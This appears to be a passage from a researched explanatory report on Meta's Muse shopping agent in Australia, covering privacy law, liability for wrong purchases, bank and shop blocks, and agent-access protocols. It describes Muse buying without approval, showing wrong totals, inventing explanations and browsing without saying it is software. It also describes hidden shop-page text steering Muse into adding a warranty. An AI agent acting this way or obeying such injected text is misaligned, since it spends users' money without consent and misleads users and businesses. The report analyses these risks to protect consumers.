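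A person who thinks Meta has breached the Act normally complains to the company and then to the regulator. Since 10 June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The claimant must show that someone intruded on her seclusion or misused information about her, that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless. Her privacy must also outweigh any competing public interest. She does not have to prove financial loss, but the law caps compensation for distress.

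This right would probably not help someone whose chat went to a stranger because of a software fault, since carelessness by Meta would not be enough for a claim. They would need evidence that Meta knew of the risk and took it without justification. A claim against a man who used Muse to search his former partner's messages would be simpler, and the Privacy Act's exemption for household affairs would not protect him.

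From 10 December 2026, the newest duty requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. This wouldn't cover choosing a kettle, but it probably would cover a property manager's program that rejects rental applicants, including applicants who used Muse to fill in the form. Organisations only have to publish a general description, and the duty does not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation or a human decision.

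### What Europeans have that Australians lack

Europeans have stronger rights on each of these points. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can object when a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use their data, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can also ask for their data to be erased in many situations, and can often insist on human involvement when a wholly automated decision seriously affects them.

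In 2025 Meta began training its AI on Europeans' public posts and comments but let them opt out, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). Melinda Claybaugh, then Meta's global privacy director, told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that Meta was using Australian adults' public posts for AI training without letting them opt out. She attributed the European option to European law.

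The gap between Australians and Europeans is smaller for Muse conversations, because Meta offers an opt-out anyway. Australians rely on Meta to keep offering it, while Europeans may have a legal right to object if Meta withdraws it. The gap is wider for people who never signed up for Muse. A European could at least object to Meta about notes on her in a friend's Muse, though she might struggle to prove they exist.

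Australia could ask Meta for the kind of commitment it made in Britain without changing Australian law. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reported that Meta voluntarily committed to monitor Muse and give information to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator. The office can use this information to follow the technology and users' experience, and to see the assessments it received during Muse's development. Meta also changed its terms after talks with the competition regulator, which called the new terms fairer but did not say which clauses had changed. Muse had opened in Australia six days earlier, and it is unconfirmed whether Australians got the same changes.

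## Who pays when Muse buys the wrong thing in Australia?

When Muse buys the wrong thing, the user nearly always pays first, because the shop has already charged her card. She then has to recover the money from the shop, her bank or Meta. It can be hard to say which of them should pay, because each may be able to blame another.

Australia has no statute written for purchases by AI agents, so older rules on contracts, faulty goods and card payments apply. Those rules were written for people who do their own shopping. They still make it clear who pays in some cases, but others depend on whether the user "authorised" the purchase, which is difficult to decide when software placed the order.

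### Is there a contract?

Under the Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made by an automated system isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each step, even if both sides used software. So neither the user nor the shop can back out of a purchase simply by saying that Muse made it. The states and territories have matching Acts, which govern many ordinary sales.

The Act doesn't settle who is party to the contract when Muse places an order. Muse can't be, because software is not a legal person. A court would probably treat the order as the user's, since it arrives with her name, address and payment, and the shop has no reason to doubt that it is hers. This is an inference from general contract law and appears to be untested in Australia.

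The same Act has a narrow rule on input errors. If a person makes a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system, and the system gives her no chance to correct it, she can withdraw the mistaken part, provided she tells the other party as soon as possible and has had no material benefit from the goods. A shopper who typed 11 grinders instead of 1 might qualify.

Muse's mistakes don't fit this rule well. It covers only errors made by a person, and Muse isn't a person. If the user gives Muse the wrong number, she makes the error in Meta's system, but her contract is with the shop. Most online checkouts also show the order before payment, which probably gives buyers enough chance to correct a mistake.

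### Faulty goods and changes of mind

The Australian Consumer Law protects the user better when something is wrong with the product. Goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit any purpose the user told the seller about. If the failure is major, the user can choose a refund or a replacement. If it is minor, the seller can choose to repair the goods instead. These guarantees don't depend on who placed the order, so buying through Muse should not weaken them.

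Buyers have no general right to a refund if they change their mind or choose badly. Many shops accept such returns under their own policies and can set conditions.

The Consumer Law may also apply to Meta. A company that supplies a service to a consumer must use due care and skill, and Muse is probably a service, since it runs on Meta's computers. A paying subscriber would have the simplest claim, and this duty is less certain to cover the free tier. Even a subscriber would have to show that Meta was careless, and one bad choice by Muse might not prove that.

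### The bank's rules

The ePayments Code covers payments that the account holder did not authorise, but not complaints about the quality of goods. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the financial regulator, administers it. The Code is voluntary, but most banks have signed up and must therefore follow it in their contracts with customers.

The Code's protection against unauthorised payments does not cover a transaction made by the user or by anyone acting with her "knowledge and consent". When the protection does apply, the bank generally must prove that she contributed to the loss before making her bear most of it. She can contribute by revealing a pass code, such as a PIN or a banking password.

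If the payment needed a pass code and the bank can't prove that the customer contributed to the loss, she normally has to cover no more than AU$150 of it. She could therefore still lose the full price of a AU$110 coffee grinder. If a payment can be made with a card number alone, she should owe nothing. So she is better off paying with a single-use virtual card than giving Muse her banking password or a security code her bank texted her.

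Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set their own rules for chargebacks. The customer's bank can ask for the money back if, for example, goods never arrived, didn't match their description or cost more than the agreed total. The shop can contest the claim. Time limits vary, but 120 days is common, and a bank may refuse a late claim. A customer who disagrees with her bank can take the dispute to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority for free.

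### Why "authorised" is hard to decide

A bank can see the shop, the amount, the time and the card, but not the user's instructions to Muse. If she told Muse to find a grinder and wait for her approval, and Muse ordered one immediately, the bank's record would look the same as if she had approved the purchase.

Suppose she had lent her card to a flatmate to buy milk, and the flatmate bought headphones. She agreed to the flatmate using the card but not to that purchase. The Code refers to a *transaction* made with her knowledge and consent, which suggests that the bank should ask whether she agreed to the headphones. But a bank could reply that she chose to hand over the card and that it had no way to know she had agreed only to milk.

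Muse involves more kinds of consent. The user may have connected a payment method, given a standing permission and approved a particular order. If the standing permission covered only June, for example, a purchase in July would fall outside it. Connecting a payment method is weak evidence that the user approved a particular order.

Muse's audit trail could settle many disputes. An entry showing when the user approved the purchase, each item and the full total would be good evidence, especially if she could send it to her bank. The words "purchase approved" alone would add little to what is already on the bank statement.

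Meta also runs the system that produces this evidence, and may be the company she is blaming. She would have her own record if she took a screenshot of the approval request before accepting it and kept her original instruction. Muse's explanation afterwards is less useful because it has invented explanations before.

American law has a similar gap. It caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at US$50, but the debit card rules generally don't protect a customer from payments made by someone she gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop them. It is unclear how that rule applies to software or the company running it. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* raised the question for American shoppers on 12 November, six days before Muse reached Australia.

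In September a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards, according to *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026). Banks have an interest here, since they handle the disputes and may have to pay for some of them. But their warning fits the Australian rules, which don't specify what a bank should do when a customer agreed to use the agent but not to the purchase.

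### The AU$120 gift, four ways

The example of the woman in Adelaide who wants a birthday present for her brother shows how these rules work together. Her limit is AU$120, and Muse has found a grinder for AU$98 plus AU$12 delivery. In each case below, the payment went through on a card.

| What goes wrong | Who is out of pocket first | Main remedy | Proof she needs | How settled is the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
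| She approves the wrong item | She is, for AU$110 | The shop's returns policy, or perhaps a claim against Meta | Her instruction and the approval request | Settled for the shop, untested for Meta |
| The charge exceeds the approved sum | She is, for the excess | A refund or chargeback if the shop overcharged | The approved total and the shop's receipt | Settled if the shop erred, untested if Muse did |
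| Muse buys without approval | She is, for AU$110 | A report to the bank, then a claim against Meta | Records showing that she gave no approval | Untested |
| The shop is fraudulent | She is, for AU$110 | A chargeback | The order and evidence of what arrived, if anything | Fairly settled, mostly under card rules |

### She approves the wrong grinder

Suppose her brother wants an electric grinder and Muse chooses a manual one. The approval request lists a "coffee grinder" and a total of AU$110, and she accepts it. If the shop's page clearly described a manual grinder, the shop has supplied what it promised and owes her no refund. A chargeback should also fail because she approved the payment and the goods match their description.

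She would have a stronger claim if the page had described the grinder as electric. The shop would then have broken the guarantee on description, and she could ask for her money back. Her brother could make the claim himself, because the Consumer Law extends these remedies to people who receive goods as gifts.

The case is harder if the grinder works but is too coarse for espresso. She told Muse that her brother makes espresso, but the guarantee on purpose applies only if she made that purpose known to the seller, so telling Muse is probably not enough. If Muse had asked the shop whether the grinder suited espresso and the shop had said yes, she would have a stronger claim and a written record of the shop's answer.

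Her claim against Meta depends on what the approval request showed. If she had typed "electric" and the request hid the model, she could argue that Meta did not design it with due care. Meta could answer that she could have opened the product page. Meta's message that users stay in control helps the company most in this case, because she made the final decision.

Suing over AU$110 would rarely be worth it, because the fee for filing a small claim could exceed the price of the grinder. For most people the shop's returns policy matters more than the law, so Muse should show that policy before asking for approval.

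### The final charge is too high

If the user approves AU$110 and the shop charges AU$125, she can ask the shop to refund the AU$15 difference and, if the shop refuses, ask her bank for a chargeback. She needs the confirmed total and the amount on her statement. If the virtual card has a limit of AU$110, the higher charge should fail.

The law helps buyers less when Muse reports the wrong total. Suppose the approval request shows AU$98 because it leaves out delivery, while the shop's checkout correctly shows AU$110. The shop has charged its advertised price, and the missing AU$12 is Muse's mistake, much like the unexplained US$5 in the CNET columnist's belt purchase.

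A court would probably hold her to the AU$110 purchase even if she argued that she never agreed to that price, because the shop received an order for that amount and had no reason to think there was a mistake. She has a better argument against Meta, which had promised to ask before buying and then asked about the wrong amount.

Under the Consumer Law, a shop must generally display a single total price. It can leave out delivery, but it must state the minimum delivery charge if it knows it. A grinder page that shows no delivery cost until the final step might therefore break the law, even if a careful shopper or agent would have found the charge before buying.

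A newer problem arises if hidden text on the shop's page makes Muse add the AU$9 warranty. The Consumer Law bans misleading conduct in trade. A court could well decide that tricking a shopper's software also misleads the shopper, but the usual cases involve people who read or heard the misleading claim themselves. She would also need a copy of the hidden text as evidence, which the shop could delete in seconds.

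### Muse buys without asking

The third outcome is the most uncertain. The user asked for suggestions, and Muse ordered the grinder without requesting approval. Meta says this should not happen, and Sentinel exists partly to prevent it.

She should contact the shop immediately, before it sends the grinder. Many shops will cancel an order at that stage, and then nobody would have to decide what she authorised. If the shop has already sent the parcel, she should leave it unopened.

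She should also report the payment to her bank and mention that an AI agent placed the order. If she calls it ordinary card fraud, the shop can reply with her correct name, delivery address and perhaps customer account, which would make it look as if she was lying when the real dispute is about whether she consented.

The bank could then reasonably accept that she consented to Muse searching but not to it buying, which would make the payment unauthorised under the ePayments Code. It could also reasonably conclude that by giving Muse the means to pay, she accepted the purchase it made. The first reading seems closer to the Code's wording, since consent has to cover the transaction, but that is an inference and a bank might disagree.

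If the bank does reverse the payment, the shop may bear the loss, even though it did nothing wrong and couldn't have known about the missing approval. It has already posted the grinder and paid for delivery. It could ask for the grinder back but might still lose the postage.

The Consumer Law protects people from demands to pay for unsolicited goods, but this rule may not help her. Parliament presumably meant it for businesses that send goods to strangers and then bill them. Goods are unsolicited only if neither the recipient nor anyone acting on her behalf requested them. The shop can argue that Muse requested the grinder on her behalf, and she can reply that Muse had no authority to do so.

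It makes the most sense for Meta to bear the loss when the approval step fails, because Meta designed that step and can find out why it failed. The user could claim that Meta did not use due care and skill, or that its promise to ask before purchases was misleading. Meta might defend the promise by showing that it had reasonable grounds for it, such as testing. One failure among millions of purchases would not make the promise misleading, but many failures that Meta knew about might.

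She has to show that she never approved the order, and it is hard to prove that something did not happen. Muse's audit trail should contain no approval, and she can ask Meta for the records it holds about her. If the trail does contain one, she will find it very hard to persuade anyone that it is wrong, unless Meta admits to a fault.

### The shop is fake

An AI agent can lead a buyer to a fake shop, though these shops also catch people who buy without AI. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported before Black Friday that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers to shops that scammers had created with AI. Software that compares prices could pick a polished page with an unusually low price.

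Suppose the woman approves the AU$110 order and nothing arrives. The ePayments Code probably won't help, because she agreed to the payment, even though the shop deceived her. She has a legal right to a refund from the seller, but it is worthless if the seller has disappeared.

A chargeback is her best chance of getting the money back. She needs the order confirmation, the promised delivery date and any messages in which she asked for the goods. If she wins and the shop has disappeared, its bank or payment company may have to bear the loss. A more careful scammer might send a cheap keyring to get a delivery record. She would then have to argue that the shop sent the wrong item, and photographs of the parcel would help.

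The user's protection depends heavily on how she pays. A bank transfer has no chargeback, so a user who accepts Muse's suggestion to pay by transfer to save AU$5 could lose the whole AU$110. A single-use card can't recover the first payment by itself, but it stops the scammer from charging her again. If another charge did go through, it would be unauthorised in the ordinary sense, and the Code should protect her.

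The Scams Prevention Framework, a law passed in 2025, may eventually give scam victims another way to seek compensation. It lets the government designate sectors, such as banking and some digital platforms, in which businesses must take reasonable steps against scams. Victims can seek compensation from a business that fails to do so. The law applies only to designated sectors, and it is uncertain whether it would cover a shopping agent.

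### What Meta's terms can and can't change

Meta's terms of use may try to settle some of these questions, but how the Australian version divides responsibility for purchases is unconfirmed. Manic observes that Muse's browsing counts as the user's own activity, which suggests that Meta would prefer users to be responsible for what the agent does.

Meta has taken that position with Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post and talk to one another. Moltbook's terms make people solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions, according to AI News' *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*. The same rule would be harder to defend for Muse, because Meta designed the agent, whereas Moltbook's users may have built or configured their own.

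Consumers can't sign away the guarantees in the Australian Consumer Law. Meta (2023) acknowledges to small firms, in its Australian terms for a business service called Horizon Managed Solutions, that the guarantees "cannot be excluded" where the law applies. If Meta's duty of care and skill applies to Muse, a term making the user responsible for everything could not remove it.

Choosing American law in the terms might not help Meta either. In 2016 the Federal Court held that Valve, the American company that runs the Steam games store, owed Australian customers these guarantees even though its contract specified the law of Washington State.

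Courts can also strike out an unfair term in a standard consumer contract. A term is unfair if it creates a significant imbalance, isn't reasonably necessary to protect the company's legitimate interests and would harm the customer. A court would probably uphold a term that makes users pay for purchases they approved. It would be much more likely to strike out one that also makes them pay when Muse skips the approval step, because only Meta can fix that fault.

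Britain's competition regulator looked at this question before Muse launched there. Radar Digital reports that the regulator wanted clear information about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and contract terms that match how the agent works. The regulator hasn't formally approved Muse and may still act. The ACCC could ask Meta for the same things under existing law.

### Link's purchase protections

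In the United States, Meta offers some help that doesn't depend on proving fault. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* reports that Meta calls Muse the first AI agent covered by the purchase protections of Stripe's Link. Those protections cover damaged or lost items and price drops, and provide fee-free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Meta described the coverage as free.

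It is unconfirmed whether these protections apply in Australia. Meta lists Link among the Australian connectors, but companies often limit such benefits to particular countries, so Australians may be able to pay with Link without being covered by its guarantees.

They would help most when the user approved the wrong item, because that is where Australian law protects her least. She could return an eligible manual grinder without a return fee, and she would not have to argue with anyone about what she told Muse. Cover for damaged goods would add less because she already has rights against the shop, though a claim through Link might be quicker.

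None of the listed protections is specifically for purchases that Muse makes without approval. A return guarantee might still solve the problem if Muse bought a grinder, but it would be less useful for a concert ticket or a custom-made cake if those were ineligible.

### The ACCC's advice and the next reforms

In late November 2026, days after Muse's Australian launch, the ACCC advised people to check AI recommendations and to set spending controls before letting agents buy. This is good advice for the grinder, because checking the recommendation might reveal a manual model or a fake shop, and a limit could stop an excessive charge. But an AU$120 limit won't prevent an unwanted AU$110 purchase, and the advice doesn't cover who pays if the control fails.

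The ACCC had been watching AI agents for at least a year. In March 2025, it recommended that it keep monitoring new digital technologies under a proposed competition regime, according to an ACCC release.

In October 2025, the Australian Treasury (2025) finished reviewing whether the Consumer Law needs changing for AI. It found the existing framework largely fit for purpose, according to MinterEllison's *Contentious AI*. The law firm agrees that AI mostly speeds up familiar legal risks. That is convincing for a faulty grinder or a misleading advertisement, but less so for an order the user never approved, where the main difficulty is a payment rule outside the Consumer Law.

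The Australian Treasury (2025) published a government warning to retailers in December that serious breaches of the Consumer Law can bring penalties of up to AU$50 million each. These penalties go to the government, so they may deter a company without repaying the person who bought the grinder.

New rules on unfair trading take effect in July 2027. Michael West Media's *Consumer watchdog bares teeth at dodgy digital sellers* describes a general ban on unfair trading practices, required disclosures for drip pricing (adding charges as a buyer moves through checkout) and new duties for subscription contracts. Clearer charges should make it easier for Muse to report the right total. The general ban might also apply to a shop that hides instructions for AI agents in its product pages.

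None of these three measures sets out how a bank should treat a purchase that an agent made without permission. A change to the ePayments Code could do that more directly, by treating such a payment as unauthorised unless the company behind the agent produces a record of the user's approval. This would put the burden of proof on the only party that has the record.

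## Will shops and banks deal with Muse?

Whether Muse can complete a purchase depends partly on shops and banks that neither the user nor Meta controls. The nine Australian partners and Shopify have agreed to work with the agent. Amazon has blocked it, and several of America's largest banks restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

### Connectors and the browser

A business has to agree to a connector, but Muse can open a public website in its browser without the business's agreement. Muse can deal with most shops only through the browser.

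PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (2026) describes how Muse handles checkout, drawing on the findings of Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the agent's code on the day of the American launch. He found one mode that fills in the shop's own card form in the browser, and two that pay through Shopify or Stripe over connections built for software. Users can also decline all three and finish the purchase themselves on the shop's site.

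Kaziukėnas found a similar split in how Muse searches for products. Shopify's catalogue gives it exact details, while browsing works almost anywhere but is slow and breaks easily.

Shops also have to guess what is visiting when an agent uses a browser. Brent Peterson, who writes about shopping by AI agents, said that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". A shop could block a paying customer's agent by mistake. Kaziukėnas expected most website operators to block agents that browse.

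Few shops had built an alternative by then. Kogan has tried one, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which shops use by publishing a file on their websites. In May 2026 the company Originality.ai checked more than three million websites for that file and found it on 26.

### Amazon's block

Amazon blocked Muse from Amazon.com by 20 September 2026, twelve days after the American launch. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). People who tried to shop there with Muse began to get an automatic message from Amazon calling the access unauthorised. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) mentions "denied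 requests", so Amazon probably asked more than once.

Amazon's transparency complaint is that Muse does not identify itself as an agent. This is fair if true, but it may not be Amazon's only reason for the block. Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and it had moved against an agent from the AI company Perplexity in late 2025. Amazon has its own shopping assistant and sells advertising that an agent has no reason to look at. Bishop describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

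It is unconfirmed whether the American block is still in place or whether Amazon's Australian store has one. An Australian can check the local store by asking Muse to look up a product there. A block affects even people who rarely use Amazon, because a price comparison that omits a large shop can give the wrong result. If a blender costs AU$89 at Kogan and AU$75 at Amazon, a user whose agent can't open Amazon might pay AU$14 too much and believe she got the best price. Muse should at least tell her which shops it could not check.

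### Does Muse disclose that it is an agent?

In late September, Tom Loosemore ran a small test of Muse on WhenIsBins, a website he built for finding British bin collection dates. The site offers an ordinary web version and two routes designed for software. Muse was not yet available in Britain, so he asked a friend in the United States to have it find the collection dates for the friend's brother. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* that Muse chose the ordinary web version, moved through it like a person and did not identify itself as an AI agent.

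The test was one request on one website. Even if Muse identified itself on half the sites it visited, a single test would have a 50% chance of missing it. The test also doesn't show whether Meta designed Muse to hide what it is or just never programmed it to identify itself. Loosemore cites a column by Jason Aten, whose complaint about private messages Meta rejected, as suggesting that Muse deliberately conceals what it is. The test does show that agents won't necessarily use a route built for them.

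Meta has a practical reason not to disclose that Muse is an agent, because declared agents are easier to block and Muse could lose access to shops that would otherwise have served it without noticing. But shops that discover undeclared agents have more reason to block everything that looks automated. Loosemore fears an arms race of this kind, in which consumers would lose out.

### The banks' refusals

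JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank by assets, refused more broadly than Amazon. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call on 13 October that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". He called such access "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" and added, "You don't want rogue agents." *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) confirms the date of the call.

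*'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan spokesperson who said the bank stops AI agents that it detects trying to enter accounts with customers' banking credentials. The bank does not object to all AI, and it still supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass on account information with the customer's permission.

Muse's finance feature works that way in the United States. Through Plaid, a company that connects apps to financial accounts, users can let Muse see their balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details. This may explain how Muse could help with money even though it reportedly can't log in to bank accounts. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could keep offering this help if more banks restricted agents.

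Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi also restrict outside tools, and that some customers share their passwords with agents. The evidence of harm is weaker. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the cases.

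Dimon also warned that responsibility for misuse could shift to customers who give agents access, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), which relied on a post on X. That is an American bank's position, and in Australia the ePayments Code would largely decide who is responsible.

Other financial companies have given AI agents limited access. Hong notes that Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. The assistants can place trades that the user approves, but they can't make payments or withdraw money.

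### The customer's choice and the bank's fraud checks

The best argument for Muse is that people have always been free to get help with their shopping. A man can send his daughter to the shops with a list without the shop having to approve her first. An agent may let someone who can't use a mouse or read a cluttered checkout page shop without asking a relative. If every large company can block agents, customers have little real choice of which one to use, and the companies with the most to lose from price comparison will be the first to block them.

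A bank's best argument for refusing Muse is that the agent's activity can look like a thief's. If someone enters the right password from a computer in a distant data centre at three in the morning, then fills in a transfer form within seconds, it could be Muse paying a customer's rent or it could be a thief. If the bank gets used to accepting such logins because many are harmless, thieves will be harder to spot, even in the accounts of customers who have never used an agent. The bank may also have to cover the loss.

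Criminals already use agents. Hong cites a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records. Those were not personal shopping agents, and the case is not evidence of how safe Muse is, but it does explain why a bank won't accept software just because it has the right password.

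The bank's argument is stronger for bank accounts than for shops. A shop that sells a blender to an undeclared agent mostly risks a return or a chargeback, while a bank could lose a customer's savings. But neither argument justifies an agent hiding that it is software, since a customer can choose her helper and still let the shop know what it is.

Australian law does not appear to give people a general right to use an AI agent at a business that refuses it. Shops can mostly decide whom to deal with, within the limits of discrimination and competition law.

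### The Personal Agent Protocol

When Hong asked about the banks, Meta pointed to a standard it is developing with Sierra, an American company that makes AI customer service agents. The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, is meant to replace what its website calls an "all or nothing" choice. At present, a company either blocks the agent or lets it sign in as the customer and do everything the customer can do.

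Suppose the woman in Adelaide wants Muse to check on her coffee grinder, and the shop has adopted Poppy. Muse first reads a small file, kept at a fixed address on the shop's website, that lists what the shop lets agents do and how to connect. She then signs in on the shop's own page, so Muse doesn't need her password, and chooses to let it see her orders but not change them. The shop gives Muse that access, and either she or the shop can cancel it later. The same limits apply if Muse opens the shop's web pages.

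A company can give agents different levels of access for different tasks. A hotel, for example, might let any agent search for rooms, show a reservation only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval to book. The company can also label a permission as covering changes that the customer cannot undo. Such a warning might have helped Matt Robb, whose permission for Marketplace messages covered more than he expected.

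Shops that adopt the protocol can still let an agent sign in with the customer's email address and password.

Sierra and Meta announced the protocol on 6 October with partners including Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. Version 1.0 came out on 13 November, five days before Muse reached Australia. According to *Bret Taylor*, Sierra's page on its co-founder and his posts, the protocol is on for everyone who uses Muse and enabled for every Shopify merchant. That should include Australian users and shops.

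Despite the announcement, shops described as "enabled" did not all support version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol in mid-November. 박 (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on a Korean forum for software developers, checked the files of three Shopify shops on 17 November and found all three still on version 0.4. The two versions are incompatible, so an agent that supports only 1.0 could not use those shops. The sample is tiny, and Shopify may have updated its files since.

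According to the same post, the early adopters also differ in what they let agents do. Mercury, an American banking service, lets agents read balances and request transfers, which must pass the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and bookings, but completing a purchase within the conversation is still in development. Synchrony, a lender that Sierra also presented as live, is only exploring what agents could do.

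Muse now looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits, so Loosemore's test might turn out differently at a site that has one. The protocol is designed to let companies decide which agents to allow, but it doesn't settle what happens when a company wants none. Meta refused Amazon's request in September, and it is unconfirmed whether Muse would now obey a refusal or go back to browsing like a person. Muse's response to a refusal is the best test of whether Meta accepts the control it is offering other companies.

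### What the banks and payment companies want

In September, before Poppy existed, six banks published principles for shopping by AI agents. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, names Bank of America and Capital One among them and says payment companies were already moving ahead. The British bank NatWest hosts the document on its website. Bank of America is asking for common rules while restricting agents in its own accounts, which makes sense if it wants the rules in place first.

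The banks' first principle, which Loosemore quotes, is that everyone in a transaction should know when an AI agent is involved and who it is acting for. They also want an auditable record that runs from the customer's instructions to the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

Payment companies are working on ways to identify AI agents. Visa, Mastercard and Singapore-based Ant International have launched a "Know-Your-Agent" framework for recognising trusted agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026). Visa also runs its own protocol, TAP. Dina's *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026) calls it a rival to Poppy, although Stripe and Shopify belong to both. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*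 (2026) describes less rivalry, because TAP proves which agent is calling while Poppy covers what the customer has allowed it to do.

A shop or bank might need proof that the visitor is Muse, that the woman in Adelaide gave Muse access to her account, and that she approved the purchase of an AU$110 grinder. The proposals differ in which of these points they cover.

| Proposal | Which agent it is | Whether she gave it access | Whether she approved this purchase | Status |
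|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | The agent identifies itself | Yes, through her sign-in and chosen permissions | A company can require approval, but signed proof is still planned | Version 1.0 released in November 2026 |
| Visa's TAP | Yes, this is its purpose | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Stripe and Shopify have joined |
| Know-Your-Agent | Yes, this is its purpose | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Announced in September 2026 |
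| The six banks' principles | Everyone should know | Everyone should know whom the agent acts for | An auditable record should show what she asked for | Principles, with no system behind them |

Proof of the purchase itself matters most in a dispute, but it is the least developed kind of proof. Signed approvals and payments tied to them are on Poppy's list of future features.

None of these systems would decide who bears the loss. Mark Neely, a business adviser in Sydney, makes this point in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026) and warns that a standard can be free to adopt but "expensive to rely on". He expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions, and Robb's "Allow Always" suggests they will. That would give whoever sets those permissions a good deal of power.

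### Australian shops and banks

The nine partners and shops on Shopify seem most likely to deal with Muse, though a partner's agreement doesn't mean that its connector can take orders. Bunnings, The Iconic and others have tried Google's agent checkout, which suggests they don't object to agents in principle, but that doesn't commit them to accepting Meta's. It is unclear whether Coles and Woolworths, the largest supermarket chains, would block Muse's browser.

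The positions of Commonwealth Bank, Westpac, NAB and ANZ on Muse are also unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether any Australian bank is among the six that published the principles. Australia has an official scheme for sharing bank data, the Consumer Data Right, which lets customers have their bank send account information to an ACCC-accredited company without handing over a password. Parliament extended the scheme in 2024 so that it could also cover actions such as payments, but only types of action that the government declares.

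That would be a better way for Muse to access an Australian bank account than using a stored password, because the bank would know who was asking and what the customer had agreed to share. It is unconfirmed whether Meta, or a company working for it, has the accreditation. For now, an Australian who wants help with a budget could download a bank statement and give it to Muse. The statement would still show Muse her spending, but Muse could not use it to move her money.
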